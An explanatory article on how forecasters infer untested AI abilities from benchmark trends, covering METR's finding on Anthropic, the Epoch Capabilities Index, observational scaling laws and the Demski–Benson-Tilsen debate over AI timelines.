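# Inferring unmeasured AI abilities from measured ones

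## What AI tests measure and what is inferred from them

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through tests, giving the same tasks to successive systems and comparing the scores over the years. These tests don't cover much of what people want to know about AI. No current test settles whether a system could run a research group or take over a law practice, for example. Forecasters therefore tend to use rising scores on measured tasks to infer how AI will perform on work that nobody has measured.

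In November 2026, for example, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a conclusion about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after about eleven weeks with the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's test scores had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single number. METR limited its conclusion to "well specified tasks", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR added that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify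 and might exaggerate the real improvement, though further automation of research could also make the estimate too low.

A day later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published its own forecast on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest of several pieces of evidence they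 used. Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, as Cotra notes, so outside readers had little besides the index. The forecast about all white-collar work therefore relied heavily on an index of easily checked tasks.

Other writers reject this kind of inference from trend lines. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that benchmark trends predict AI can handle with what OpenAI and Google have reported about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. People online share METR's best-known chart, which tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence on that question, partly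 because its tasks are so unlike real ones.

### Benchmarks, floors and ceilings

A benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers (Desai, Truong and colleagues, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026). An evaluator sends each item to the model and marks the answer. A program checks multiple-choice answers against a key, and a second language model often judges free-form answers. The score is usually the share of items the model got right, and it holds only for the conditions of the test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists several conditions that matter a good deal, including the wording of the prompt, the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and feeds it results) and the amount of computing the model may use for an answer. These conditions are often all different in everyday use.

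A score stops distinguishing between systems near either end of its range. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles benchmark results, points out that a really bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Statisticians call these the floor effect and the ceiling effect. On a test with four answer options per question, the floor is about 25%, the score expected from blind guessing. The ceiling can be below 100% because some benchmarks contain many faulty items, and a system that answers a faulty item correctly may lose the point.

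Between the two ends, score and ability typically follow an S-shaped curve. One common form is

$$\text{score} = g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{-k(a-d)}}$$

where *a* is the system's ability, *d* the difficulty of the benchmark, *k* the steepness of the curve and *g* the score from guessing. Take *g* = 0 and *k* = 1. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two more units of ability lift it to 88%, another two to 98%, and the two after that add less than 2 points. A flattening line of scores is therefore compatible with perfectly steady progress, and a sudden jump may only mean that systems have reached the steep part of the curve. Ranking two systems by score is a good deal safer than saying how far apart they are.

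Some measures, such as prediction error, fall as models improve. Prediction error measures how badly a model guesses the next piece of text. It cannot fall to zero, because nobody could predict every word that people write. Problems with such measures arise near their lower limit.

### Four steps from a score to a forecast

Forecasts like those of November 2026 involve four inferences: from a test score to the ability the test's makers meant to measure, from that ability to other abilities, from today's systems to future ones, and from abilities to effects in the world.

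A score can mislead even about the ability being tested. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is named for. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models alike. For labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", rankings often agreed as closely between benchmarks with different labels as between those with the same label. BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did, at least when scored for accuracy. It is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for recent commercial releases. Tests with different labels may agree because they measure the same ability, or because they measure separate abilities that happened to rise together in these 53 models. Rankings alone cannot distinguish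 these explanations, and the difference matters when inferring unmeasured abilities from measured ones.

Whether an inference from a tested ability to other abilities holds depends partly on how one describes what the test showed. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", if that word means either examined before a certain date and green, or not examined by then and blue. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a high score on a legal test fits "general legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions when the relevant texts are supplied" equally well. These descriptions lead to different expectations when a lawyer wants a memo that requires finding the current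 law. More test questions of the same type would not help to choose between them.

Extending an inference from today's systems to future ones assumes that the trend will continue and that whatever links the tested ability to the untested one will still link them. Forecasters often treat these two assumptions as one.

The last step is an inference about the world outside the system. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks built from realistic digital work. They expect AI systems that improve on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI can automate an entire digital profession.

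Good evidence for each step separately is not good evidence for the whole chain. Reynolds gives the example of a law firm. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both findings can be true while the tool leaves out a controlling case on 20% of requests, an error that the legal test did not measure and the reviewers were not looking for. One final memo in five is then defective, which multiplying 90% by 99% would not reveal.

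The subject here is the second step, inferring untested abilities from a tested one. A dimension of ability is a way in which two systems can differ while being equal in other respects. If all abilities varied along a single dimension, a test of one would also test the rest. Transfer is improvement on tasks that developers neither trained for nor measured, following improvement on tasks that they did. A plausible example comes from Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), which reports that models have got better at puzzles from a game whose name the testers keep secret, and which developers probably never trained them on.

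### The shrinking observed variable

An observed variable is a quantity that someone measures, such as a score, an index of scores or a prediction error. As AI improves, it can shrink in two senses.

As scores on a test approach the ceiling, or errors approach the floor, the test has less room to distinguish better systems. This had happened to METR's software tasks by early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate that one model could complete tasks about 12 hours long, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

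The other sense concerns how much of what matters the variable covers. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 60 for programming that a test can check and 40 for deciding what to build, which no test covers. When AI can do none of this work, the test covers 60% of what AI can't yet do. Once AI can do 54 of the programming hours but none of the deciding, the test covers only 6 of the remaining 46 hours, or 13%. The share falls even though the test hasn't changed, because AI can now do most of the work the test measures.

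Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, treats the two problems as different in kind. Harder tasks of the same sort would restore METR's ability to tell strong models apart. They would do little to address the fact that real workplace tasks are connected to other tasks and involve other people, or that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. A benchmark can have one problem without the other. For example, a set of very hard mathematics problems may leave plenty of room for scores to rise and still cover almost nothing of a manager's job.

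The measured share can also grow again when evaluators add tasks that cover the missing work, as METR did in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes added tasks that call for judgement, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. But people have to grade tasks like this, which makes them slow and expensive. Even Desai and colleagues, who set out to cover as many abilities as they could, left out every benchmark that needed human graders.

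### Two abilities and one line

An invented example shows why the share matters for forecasting. Let *x* be an ability that a benchmark measures, and *y* one that no benchmark measures but that experts can roughly estimate in retrospect. Over four generations of models, *x* and *y* each rise by 10 points per generation because developers make the models larger. For the fifth generation, developers change their method and add training aimed at *x*, which raises *x* by 20 points and *y* by 2.

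| Generation | What developers changed | *x* (measured) | *y* (unmeasured) | *y* according to the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | starting point | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | larger model | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | larger model | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | larger model | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | training aimed at *x* | 60 | 42 | 60 |

In the first four generations, each one-point rise in *x* came with a one-point rise in *y*, so a forecaster who saw only *x* would have predicted *y* very well. The same rule predicts a rise of 20 in *y* for the fifth generation, ten times the true figure. The forecaster could not have foreseen this error from the first four rows, where *x* and *y* look like a single dimension. Even with the fifth row included, the correlation hardly shows the break, since it is still 0.94 across all five generations. A high correlation across past models depends on how developers made those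 models, and it may not hold if they make the next ones differently.

What the forecaster needed to know was why the two abilities had moved together. Real benchmark scores correlate strongly too, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. Companies may work on many fields at once, for instance by buying training data for each, so that scores rise together without any deeper link. Or there may be some general ability underneath, a little like IQ in people. On the first account, an ability that nobody works on could easily fall behind. On the second, training aimed at *x* might well raise *y* by 18 points instead of 2, and the old line would hold up rather well. (The line can also err on the low side, if developers put their effort into *y* and nobody outside measures it.)

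The change of method in the example has a real counterpart in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research, so the worry has some basis. The example's 2 points for *y* are made up, so they don't show how large the real figure is.

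AI forecasters and their critics take three broad positions on whether measured trends carry over to unmeasured abilities. Some hold that they do, well enough to forecast with. Some hold that a trend applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. Others start from the trend and estimate how much longer each missing ability will take. They disagree about whether AI abilities vary along one dimension or many, and about how tasks come to be measured, since tasks that are easy to test may also be easy to train AI on. They also disagree about whether gains on automatically graded tasks extend to work that is hard to grade, what falling prediction error shows, and what to learn from earlier forecasts that some missing ability would hold AI back.

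## The case that measured trends carry over to unmeasured abilities

The main reason to trust trend lines is that scores on very different tests have risen together. Models that do better at competition mathematics also tend to do better at fixing software bugs and answering science questions, although different people wrote the tests for different purposes. It would be strange if the models that lead on all the existing tests did badly on a new test in an untested field, or if later models did no better on it than earlier ones. A forecaster who accepts this reasoning doesn't need a test for every ability. Anyone who thinks a particular ability will stay behind has to explain what makes it different from the many that have risen together.

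Two statistical methods, Epoch AI's index and a 2024 approach called observational scaling laws, quantify this reasoning. A separate argument draws on the history of training methods and doesn't rely on correlations between tests.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Models from different years often have no tests in common, because evaluators stop using tests that have become too easy. In data published by Epoch AI, for example, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on a mock version of the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Those two scores are not directly comparable, but GPT-4 was tested on both, scoring 92% on the school problems and 1% on the mock competition. It was far ahead of Llama 2 on one test and far behind GPT-5 on the other, so the three models can be ranked. The index uses overlaps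 like this to link dozens of benchmarks.

Its formula is the S-shaped curve relating score to ability, without the allowance for guessing:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *m* is a model and *b* is a benchmark. *C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's ability, which the index reports, and *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. The slope *α<sub>b</sub>* sets how quickly scores rise with ability around the 50% mark. It is higher when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard than when they range from easy to hard, because a model that can do one of several equally hard tasks needs only slightly more ability to do most of them.

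Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The inverse of σ maps 88% to ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so the first model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. It maps 27% to ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, so the second model is 1 unit below. The models are 3 units apart, whatever the difficulty. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so researchers have to estimate them together with the abilities. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these models overlapped too little with the others. Their program started with every ability and difficulty at 0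 and every slope at 1. It then adjusted all the values together to minimize the squared differences between the scores they implied and the actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. A model gets a high ability estimate if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a high difficulty estimate if able models do badly on it.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the implied scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore fixed one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses another scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks in the index and has added Bayesian statistics to account for the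 uncertainty in each value.

Giving each model a single number is a drastic simplification, as the researchers admit, but on average that number accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the misses reflect where companies had put their effort. Claude models were better at fixing software bugs than their overall ability implied, and several were worse at GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench.

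### What the index has predicted

The researchers first used the index to measure the pace of progress. The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend continues in a straight line, there will be about three more increases of that size by October 2028. The same method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because companies quickly adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

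Two other uses gave rougher results. The researchers estimated that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell about sixfold a year, but estimates ranged from no fall to fiftyfold. They also tested whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of runs without acceleration. In the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, when the yearly rise went from 0.35 to 0.69 units.

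The evidence so far comes only from tests that went into the index. METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, provides a better check because METR's tasks weren't among the 38 benchmarks. The researchers fitted a line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, against 62% for the median single benchmark. A forecaster who knew METR's results for some models could therefore have used the index to guess the others fairly well. However, several benchmarks in the index also consist of software tasks, so the time horizon measures an ability similar to some that the index already covers.

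Developers might also have inflated the trend by targeting particular tests. To check, the researchers took benchmarks from 2024 or later and compared nine that at least one leading developer had publicly reported with ten that none had. Estimated abilities were only 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which is less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. This is fairly good evidence that the rise doesn't come from developers improving their scores on a few well-known benchmarks. But a comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss a moderate gap, and a company can train hard on a skill without reporting a test of it.

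### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to predict how strong models would do on one kind of task from their scores on other kinds. Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's results to the computing used to train it, and finding one usually requires training a series of models. Ruan and colleagues instead compared the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks.

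Eight scores give each model a position in a space with eight directions. A technique named principal component analysis finds the direction along which the models differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first direction alone accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, the second leaned towards mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. The researchers then assumed that a model's score on some other task depends only on its position along these three directions:

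$$\text{score on another task}\approx\sigma(\beta_1S_1+\beta_2S_2+\beta_3S_3+\alpha)$$

*S*<sub>1</sub> to *S*<sub>3</sub> are the model's positions. The weights *β* and the constant *α* come from models that have already taken the other task.

Ruan and colleagues estimated the weights from 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Other researchers had called these tasks "emergent" because small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Ruan and colleagues could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply, even from models that scored barely above chance. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse, since some model families gain more ability than others from the same amount of compute.

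The researchers also tested the formula on agents, systems that take many actions in a row to reach a goal. They held back the best 10% of models on two agent benchmarks, including GPT-4, and fitted the formula to models that scored more than 10 points lower. The predictions for GPT-4 came close to its actual scores and relied heavily on results from a programming test. The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and compared them that September with 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to old data, because the researchers had committed to the formulas before seeing the results.

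That same month OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Ruan and colleagues had mostly tested models with simple prompting and left methods that use more computation at answer time to later work, so their success is little evidence of how well the formulas would have predicted the performance of reasoning models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives models four scores instead of one, for scientific knowledge, fluid intelligence (roughly, solving unfamiliar problems), agentic abilities and older question-answering tests. By summer 2026 models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge, while human experts still led on fluid intelligence, so abilities can evidently rise together and still reach human level at different times.

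Both methods can predict scores on a task only if at least some models have already been scored on it, because those scores are needed to estimate the weights in one formula and the difficulty in the other. If nobody has measured an ability, the correlations suggest that it is rising, but they don't show how far models are from a given score. For example, the existing scores don't indicate whether an untested kind of work has a difficulty of 3 or 6. Starting from GPT-5's value of 2.65 and rising 0.55 units a year, models would reach a 50% score in about eight months if the difficulty is 3, and in about six years if it is 6.

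### Why the scores rise together

Even the claim that an untested ability is improving depends on why the tested ones are improving. Epoch AI offers two explanations. One is that the tested abilities share an underlying ability, which would be evidence that abilities nobody works on are improving too. The other is that companies work on each field separately, in which case the trend extends only to the fields they pay to improve. Those could include most office jobs if companies buy training data for them, but a forecaster would then learn more from the companies' budgets than from their models' test scores.

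Epoch AI designed the index to capture a broad ability that is useful across many tasks, but the index alone can't show whether measured trends carry over to unmeasured abilities. The formula would produce a sensible-looking number from any set of scores that rose together, for whatever reason.

Tasks that developers have probably neglected provide better evidence. In MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild large software packages from scratch, Epoch AI found that models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. The rare languages have much less training material, so much of the skill must carry over. That favors a shared ability, at least within programming. But Claude and Gemini are strong in different fields, which suggests that developers' separate efforts in each field matter too. Epoch AI considers it less clear how much skill carries over to tasks further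 from the training material, including work that is hard to grade.

One newer test doesn't fit the pattern so far. Epoch AI has models play a long strategic board game repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience. They play reasonably well from the start, but by August 2026 they had shown little or no improvement with repetition. A future test will probably show the usual rise if it measures how well models perform, but the case is weaker if it measures how much they learn from experience.

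### The curve and the choice of tests

According to Epoch AI, the index has a linear scale, so in theory a 10-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on it. Critics object that the distances come from the curve assumed to relate scores to ability. On the S-shaped curve, a step from 50% to 88% counts the same as one from 88% to 98%. If scores instead rise in a straight line with ability up to 100%, the first step is nearly four times as large as the second, and progress seems to be slowing sharply.

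A large set of overlapping benchmarks leaves less freedom than this, because other tests can still separate the top models. Even so, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the straight-line version fitted its data about as well as the S-shaped one. Its distances between models also don't always match people's impressions. It puts GPT-5 about 1 unit above GPT-4 and GPT-4 about 0.6 above GPT-3, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later step seem smaller, and that sparse data make the values for older models unreliable.

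This objection doesn't undermine the broad order of the models or the finding that a model good at one test tends to be good at others. Claims about the pace of improvement are less certain. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but that ratio comes from comparing distances on different parts of such a scale, and a different curve could change it.

Critics also point out that test makers design benchmarks to tell the latest models apart and drop those that no longer can. Around the time reasoning models appeared, they released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit such models well. Some of the acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from the change in tests. The researchers checked how much their trend depended on particular benchmarks by dropping some at random in each of 100 trials, and the yearly rise nearly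 always stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. The result therefore doesn't depend on a small group of tests, but dropping tests at random can't expose a bias that most of them share. The researchers think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Despite this objection, the position still supports a narrower prediction that if the same people write another benchmark of the usual kind next year, its scores will probably rise with those on existing benchmarks. The prediction does not cover running a research group or a law practice, because that work differs systematically from benchmark tasks in that it takes months and the results are hard to grade.

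### New methods for old limits

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, has a reason to expect the missing abilities that doesn't depend on how well existing scores correlate. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he began by extrapolating from successive GPT models, which had written first like schoolchildren and then like university students. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learn from human writing, which would explain a stop there. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as it stood.

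Demski was persuaded anyway by how companies had responded when a method approached its limits. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write in large quantities. With ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI added training on human judgements of answers, which raised the limit to people's ability to recognize a good answer. The reasoning models of September 2024 raised it again through reinforcement learning, because programs can check answers far above human level. Changing the training method can break the link between measured and unmeasured abilities, but on Demski's account it is also how models gain the abilities they lack.

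An attendee at an earlier live debate between the two compared this to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for every shortcoming anyone named, but there would always be another that nobody had thought of. Demski answered that this is a serious problem for AI safety, where the first miss could be fatal, but that researchers trying to make AI more capable have "infinite retries" and so don't need a complete theory of intelligence in advance. He also cited the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train models on about as much language as a person learns from. Those models had reached roughly the level of GPT-2, which he would once have thought impossible.

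Retries make eventual success more likely, but not necessarily soon. At one major change of method every two years, ten separate missing abilities could take twenty years. Demski argues that AI only has to keep improving at the skills that speed up AI research, above all programming and acting as an agent, because faster research can then supply the other abilities. He thinks even a fairly unoriginal AI would help a great deal, because the field has many more ideas than people to implement them. As an example, he imagines AI carrying out in a few weeks a professor's research plan that would occupy generations of graduate students for 30 years.

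This makes the inference from tests considerably easier. Judgement or originality need not be improving now, as long as tests measure the abilities that matter most for AI research, and programming is among the abilities that benchmarks cover best. The weak point is the assumption that implementation limits the pace of AI research. If progress depends mainly on rare new ideas, as Benson-Tilsen believes, faster programming won't bring them much sooner.

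Demski began the exchange with a probability of around 50% that AI would be rapidly improving itself by about 2029. Near the end, he said this would require AI research assistants capable of major innovation, produced either by one or two more changes of method or by larger training runs before funding for those runs ran short around 2028. He had already put the chance that larger runs alone would bring superintelligence by mid-2030 at no more than 10%. He then lowered his 50% estimate to about 30%. He still expected companies to keep finding new methods, but at the past rate there was time for only one or two more.

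## The case that a trend speaks only for the tasks it was measured on

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thought even Demski's 30% estimate lacked support. Benson-Tilsen had summarized the usual argument that general AI will arrive soon in three steps: AI systems keep succeeding at tasks they used to fail; they may still do much worse on truly novel or creative tasks; but current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too, because the list of successes keeps growing. The last step extends a pattern from one kind of task to another, and he wanted to know what justified it. He objected mainly to the confidence of such forecasts. If Demski had put the chance of general AI by 2030 at 15%, he would have disagreed but found the number less strange.

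### Each idea as a separate dimension

Benson-Tilsen uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to find new ways of figuring things out, and to use the results to change the world as humanity has. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he argues that people will probably first build it by combining several significant ideas. Some of these are known, including search, probability distributions and gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps that reduce its error. He thinks, without great confidence, that others are still missing. A computer program doesn't contain such ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge until somebody works out how it will bear weight.

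Benson-Tilsen treats each idea as a separate dimension in the space of possible designs. Suppose the number of horses pulling a carriage has gone from one to two, four and eight. Extending the trend would lead us to expect that a team of horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented several other technologies. Adding horses brought diminishing returns, as he thinks any single dimension eventually does. A chart of vehicle power would show steady growth through all these changes, so we could learn little from it about how far horses, or any other fixed set of ideas, can go.

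Demski agreed with most of this but drew a different lesson for AI. He thought machine learning methods perform about equally well given similar effort and computing power, so the field may need better execution more than new ideas. He also thought it mattered a great deal that many people are trying to build general AI. If one ignored people's efforts to build things, the same reasoning would show that bridges are always a long way off. Benson-Tilsen granted that builders make a bridge much more likely, but said one would want to have seen its core parts work before predicting that they will finish within a few years. Whether today's models provide that evidence for general AI depends on whether their successes show its core parts working.

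### The missing update

A person who talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, can usually do related things, such as recognizing its structures in an unfamiliar problem or saying what would change if a structure lacked one of its properties. Listeners therefore infer that the person understands it. Benson-Tilsen thinks this inference fails for language models because developers have optimized them for the kinds of task that produce such talk. Demski had noticed something similar by 2025. He found no flaw in models' textbook explanations of category theory, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly novel way. He had not yet tried this with reasoning models.

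When models began to write fluently and pass exams, many observers concluded that developers had built something surprisingly general. Benson-Tilsen accepts that conclusion but thinks people should also have concluded that fluent writing and exam success need less general intelligence than everyone had assumed. He calls this the missing update.

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, recalls in *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) that people once expected a computer that could play chess to have mastered thinking, because the only chess players they knew were human. Programmers then built decent chess programs using methods that had little to do with general intelligence. Newman saw the same pattern in GPT-4's success on the Advanced Placement biology exam. Five years earlier, almost anyone would have said the exam required substantial reasoning, but shallow reasoning and a huge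 store of knowledge seemed to be enough.

Demski partly agreed. He had expected such fluent conversation to come with much more understanding, and was surprised when it didn't. But he thought the missing abilities might still come later, just as the first airplanes lacked much that later ones had.

If an AI succeeds at a task and we don't raise our estimate of its general intelligence, we need some support beyond the success itself. If every success proved that a task had been easy, no success could ever count as evidence of general intelligence. The best support comes from failures on closely related tasks that real understanding would have made easy, such as Demski's category theory questions. That support weakens whenever newer models stop failing them.

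### How far a rising score should move a forecaster

The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose there are two hypotheses about rising scores. On one, *G*, models are gaining general ability. On the other, *T*, developers are training them for particular kinds of task. Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how to revise the odds between them after an observation *E*:

$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(T\mid E)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(T)}\times\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid T)}$$

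The last fraction is the probability of the observation under general ability divided by its probability under task-specific training. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and a rising score has a probability of 0.9 under general ability and 0.6 under task-specific training, the odds of general ability go from 1 to 1.5, which is a probability of only 0.60. If scores also rise on tasks that nobody trained for, and this has a probability of 0.8 under general ability and 0.2 under task-specific training, the odds increase by a factor of 4.

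| Observation | Probability under general ability | Probability under task-specific training | Belief in general ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| A benchmark score rises | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Scores also rise on tasks nobody trained for | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.86 |

Task-specific training would probably have produced the first rise without any general ability, so it largely explains the rise away. The missing update changes one number in this calculation. Someone who thought that task-specific training had only a 0.1 chance of raising the score would have raised their belief in general ability from 0.50 to 0.90. On learning that such training often works, they should raise the 0.1 to something like 0.6, which lowers their belief in general ability to 0.60.

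Rising scores on many benchmarks may still be weak evidence of general ability. If ten benchmarks each multiplied the odds of general ability by 1.5, even odds would become a 98% probability. But that calculation assumes the ten results are independent, and one company's training program may have produced all of them. Newman compares this to tennis. A player who wins all four Grand Slam tournaments is extremely impressive, but nobody expects them to win the Tour de France. He thought the successes on a popular 2023 chart of AI progress, such as reading comprehension and code generation, were also alike, because each task needed no background on the situation and took a qualified person a few minutes. Models have since succeeded at far longer tasks, so he drew the boundary too narrowly, but his warning against counting similar successes separately still holds.

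Some evidence of the more informative kind is that models have improved at a puzzle game that developers probably never trained them on, and that they rebuild software in rare programming languages nearly as well as in common ones. So the claim that a trend applies only to the exact tasks behind it is too strong. Such results should count for more the further the new tasks are from the training. A rare programming language is fairly close to a common one, so with training aimed at programming, the probability of success there might be 0.6 instead of 0.2. That change lowers the final figure in the table from 0.86 to 0.67.

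### A source that is running out

Demski compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. The water was less than an inch deep for a long time but is now several feet deep, and he worried that it would soon overflow. Benson-Tilsen replied that the recent rise came from the opening of a second dam upstream, which stood for the huge store of human writing that models learn from. He said this dam had opened a little, then a lot, and now couldn't open any further. He acknowledged that other streams might have closed dams of their own, and that nobody knew how many of them would cause a flood.

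He also doubted that the writing contains what models would need most. Mathematicians publish their results but seldom describe the false starts and discarded combinations of ideas that led to them, so published work gives a model few examples of that search. Pólya and Hadamard, who wrote about how mathematicians think, are exceptions. Demski thought the gap would close more gradually. He expected that as models got better at proving theorems, they would need new abstractions in their work and so learn to invent them.

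Demski replied to the image of the upper dam that much of its water might still be on the way, or that it might burst another dam by helping researchers combine what they already know. He believes AI has suffered for more than 50 years because nobody could combine the findings of separate papers in one system.

When developers began to run short of new text, they turned to reinforcement learning, and the yearly rise in Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024. So running out of one source of improvement doesn't by itself predict a plateau. Benson-Tilsen's point still matters for interpreting the index, because the later gains have a different cause from the earlier ones and may come with different abilities. Text covers nearly everything people write about, whereas reinforcement learning favors tasks whose results can be checked, so the index could keep rising while some abilities that used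 to rise with it fall behind.

### Why benchmarks might miss the missing abilities

Benchmark tasks are generally short, have a clear right answer and resemble one another. Benson-Tilsen thinks evaluators need these features in practice, because they have to run many tasks and compare the results, but that the same features make a benchmark less informative about general intelligence. The abilities he considers the best signs of understanding take a long time to show, are hard to score and have few recorded examples. Scores could therefore rise on every benchmark while those abilities barely changed.

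Training favors the same tasks. It mostly rewards single, fairly brief attempts, and researchers choose their methods based largely on small trial runs. Evolution, by contrast, selected for whatever helped an organism over its whole life, whether a mental process took half a second or five years. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects AI to be far more lopsided in its abilities than animal minds are, and Demski agreed.

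Newman, in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025), gives another reason why task length matters. When a model practises a task and learns only whether it succeeded, each attempt yields roughly one bit of information. Minute-long attempts can yield over a thousand bits a day, but a month-long project yields one bit a month. Companies can run many attempts at once, and AI often works faster than people, so this makes training on long tasks harder but not impossible. Splitting a project into short pieces helps less than one might hope, because a programmer who finishes one part usually understands the rest better, and much of that learning is lost if a separate agent does each part and then forgets it.

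Newman adds that benchmarks simplify a task's output as well as its input. A program may produce the right results but duplicate existing code or add needless complexity. It still passes the benchmark, and the problems appear months later when other people have to change the code.

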